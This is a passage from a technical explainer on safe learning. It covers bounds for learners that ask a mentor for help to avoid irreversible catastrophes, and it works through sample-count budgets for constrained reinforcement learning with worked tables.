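This standard is much stricter than the usual one. A learner that makes 1,000 mistakes in a million rounds has an error rate of 0.1 percent, which would count as a success in most theory. If each mistake has a 1 percent chance of being fatal, the learner survives with probability 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000.

Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's advice carries over between similar situations. If two situations are a distance x apart, using the advice for one in the other raises the risk of catastrophe by at most Lx, for some constant L. Even so, they prove that if the share of situations in which a learner asks for advice shrinks towards zero, the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, given a long enough sequence.

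The proof represents situations as numbers from 0 to 1 and divides that range into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing which is safe in one section gives no information about the others. Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and L = 1, and the learner asks 1,000 questions. The learner asks nothing in at least 9,000 sections and can only guess there, so it chooses wrongly in about 450,000 rounds. Each wrong action has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and a 1 in 40,000 chance on average. The expected number of catastrophes is therefore about 11, and the learner has about a 1 in 80,000 chance of surviving, while the mentor would certainly have survived.

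The way out is to assume that the mentor's policy is not arbitrary but belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn by ordinary means. The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues then combines two rules:

- It keeps a weight for each policy in (a finite approximation of) the class, asks the mentor at random times, and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the answers. This limits the number of mistakes.
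- Before it takes an action, it checks whether the mentor has recommended the same action in a similar situation. If not, it asks. This limits how dangerous any one mistake can be.

Both the regret and the share of rounds with a question approach zero as the number of rounds T grows. When n numbers describe each situation, the regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring logarithmic and problem-dependent factors. The table gives the values of these expressions for a million rounds.

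| Numbers that describe a situation | Extra risk of catastrophe | Share of rounds with a question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.06 | 25% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% |

With ten numbers, reducing the first expression to 0.01 would take 10⁴² rounds. The result shows that a learner can eventually become safe and independent, but for situations as complex as a camera image, the rates alone give no useful guarantee. They are upper bounds, so a better algorithm may exist.

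Both assumptions are necessary. If advice did not carry over between similar situations, any wrong action could be fatal, so the learner would have to avoid every mistake. Plaut and colleagues prove that this is impossible even for some learnable classes. The mentor must also be careful, because a learner that does as well as a reckless mentor is also reckless.

This model compares the learner's actions with the mentor's in the same sequence of situations, so it does not fully describe a system in which each action determines the next state. Plaut and colleagues left that case open for systems with irreversible actions and no restarts. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, a 2025 sequel, addresses it and reports that any algorithm that performs well in the standard setting can be turned into one that avoids catastrophe by the same rule of following the algorithm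 in familiar states and asking for help elsewhere. When this result is applied to irreversible systems, the model's risk of catastrophe represents the probabilities of certain transitions.

### A budget in orders of magnitude

An operator can combine the bounds from the earlier sections into a rough budget. Take a system with 100 states, 10 actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, and let h be the effective horizon of 10 steps. Without constants and logarithms, the worst-case numbers of samples are:

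- SAh³/ε² = 10⁶ with no constraint,
- SAh⁵/(ε²ζ²) = 10⁸ under a strict limit on expected cost with a margin of ζ = 1,
- SA·(h³/ε² + h/ρ²) = 10⁸ under a limit on the probability of disaster with a margin of ρ = 0.01.

If a machine takes one step per minute, 10⁶ steps take about two years and 10⁸ take 190 years. A fleet of 1,000 machines could take 10⁸ steps in about ten weeks. But both limits apply only to the finished policy, not to the learning period. If one exploratory step in a thousand causes an accident, 10⁸ steps cause about 100,000 accidents.

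The next table shows what the operator can save by changing the problem.

| Change | No constraint | Limit on expected cost | Limit on probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁶ | 10⁸ | 10⁸ |
| 5 actions instead of 10 | 5 × 10⁵ | 5 × 10⁷ | 5 × 10⁷ |
| Horizon of 5 steps, ε = 1 | 1.3 × 10⁵ | 3.1 × 10⁶ | 5 × 10⁷ |
| Horizon of 5 steps, ε = 0.5 | 5 × 10⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁷ | 5 × 10⁷ |
| ε = 2 | 2.5 × 10⁵ | 2.5 × 10⁷ | 10⁸ |
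| Margin twice as wide | 10⁶ | 2.5 × 10⁷ | 2.6 × 10⁷ |

Removing half of the actions halves every sample count. In a real system, it also means that nobody has to try the removed actions to learn what they do. The operator gives up any extra utility those actions would have added, and ε does not limit that loss because it measures only the gap to the best remaining policy.

Much of the apparent saving from a shorter horizon, the largest in the table, comes from accepting twice the relative error at ε = 1. At ε = 0.5, the relative accuracy stays the same and the sample count without a constraint falls only by half. The table also assumes that the margin ζ stays at 1. If ζ shrinks with the horizon to 0.5, both sample counts for the cost limit are four times as large, and the saving at the same relative accuracy is again only a factor of 2. A shorter horizon also gives much less weight to delayed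 harm. Damage 20 steps from now counts for 12 percent of its full weight at γ = 0.9, but only 1.2 percent at γ = 0.8, which corresponds to a horizon of 5 steps.

Loosening ε to 2 means accepting a policy that may lose a fifth of the largest possible value. This cuts the number of samples by a factor of 4 in the first two columns, but barely reduces it under the limit on probability, where nearly all the samples are used to check safety.

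The drawback of a wider margin depends on how the operator gets it. Raising the limit on expected cost widens ζ but permits more harm. A safer fallback, such as an off switch, widens ζ without permitting more harm, but someone has to build it. When the limit is on probability, the operator chooses ρ directly, and a larger ρ lets the learner ignore more policies close to the limit, possibly including the best one.

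If the operator combines two changes, using five actions and a fallback that doubles ζ, the number of samples needed under the cost limit falls from 10⁸ to about 1.3 × 10⁷. At one step per minute, a single machine would still take 24 years to collect them, so nearly all would have to come from a simulator and would carry its errors.
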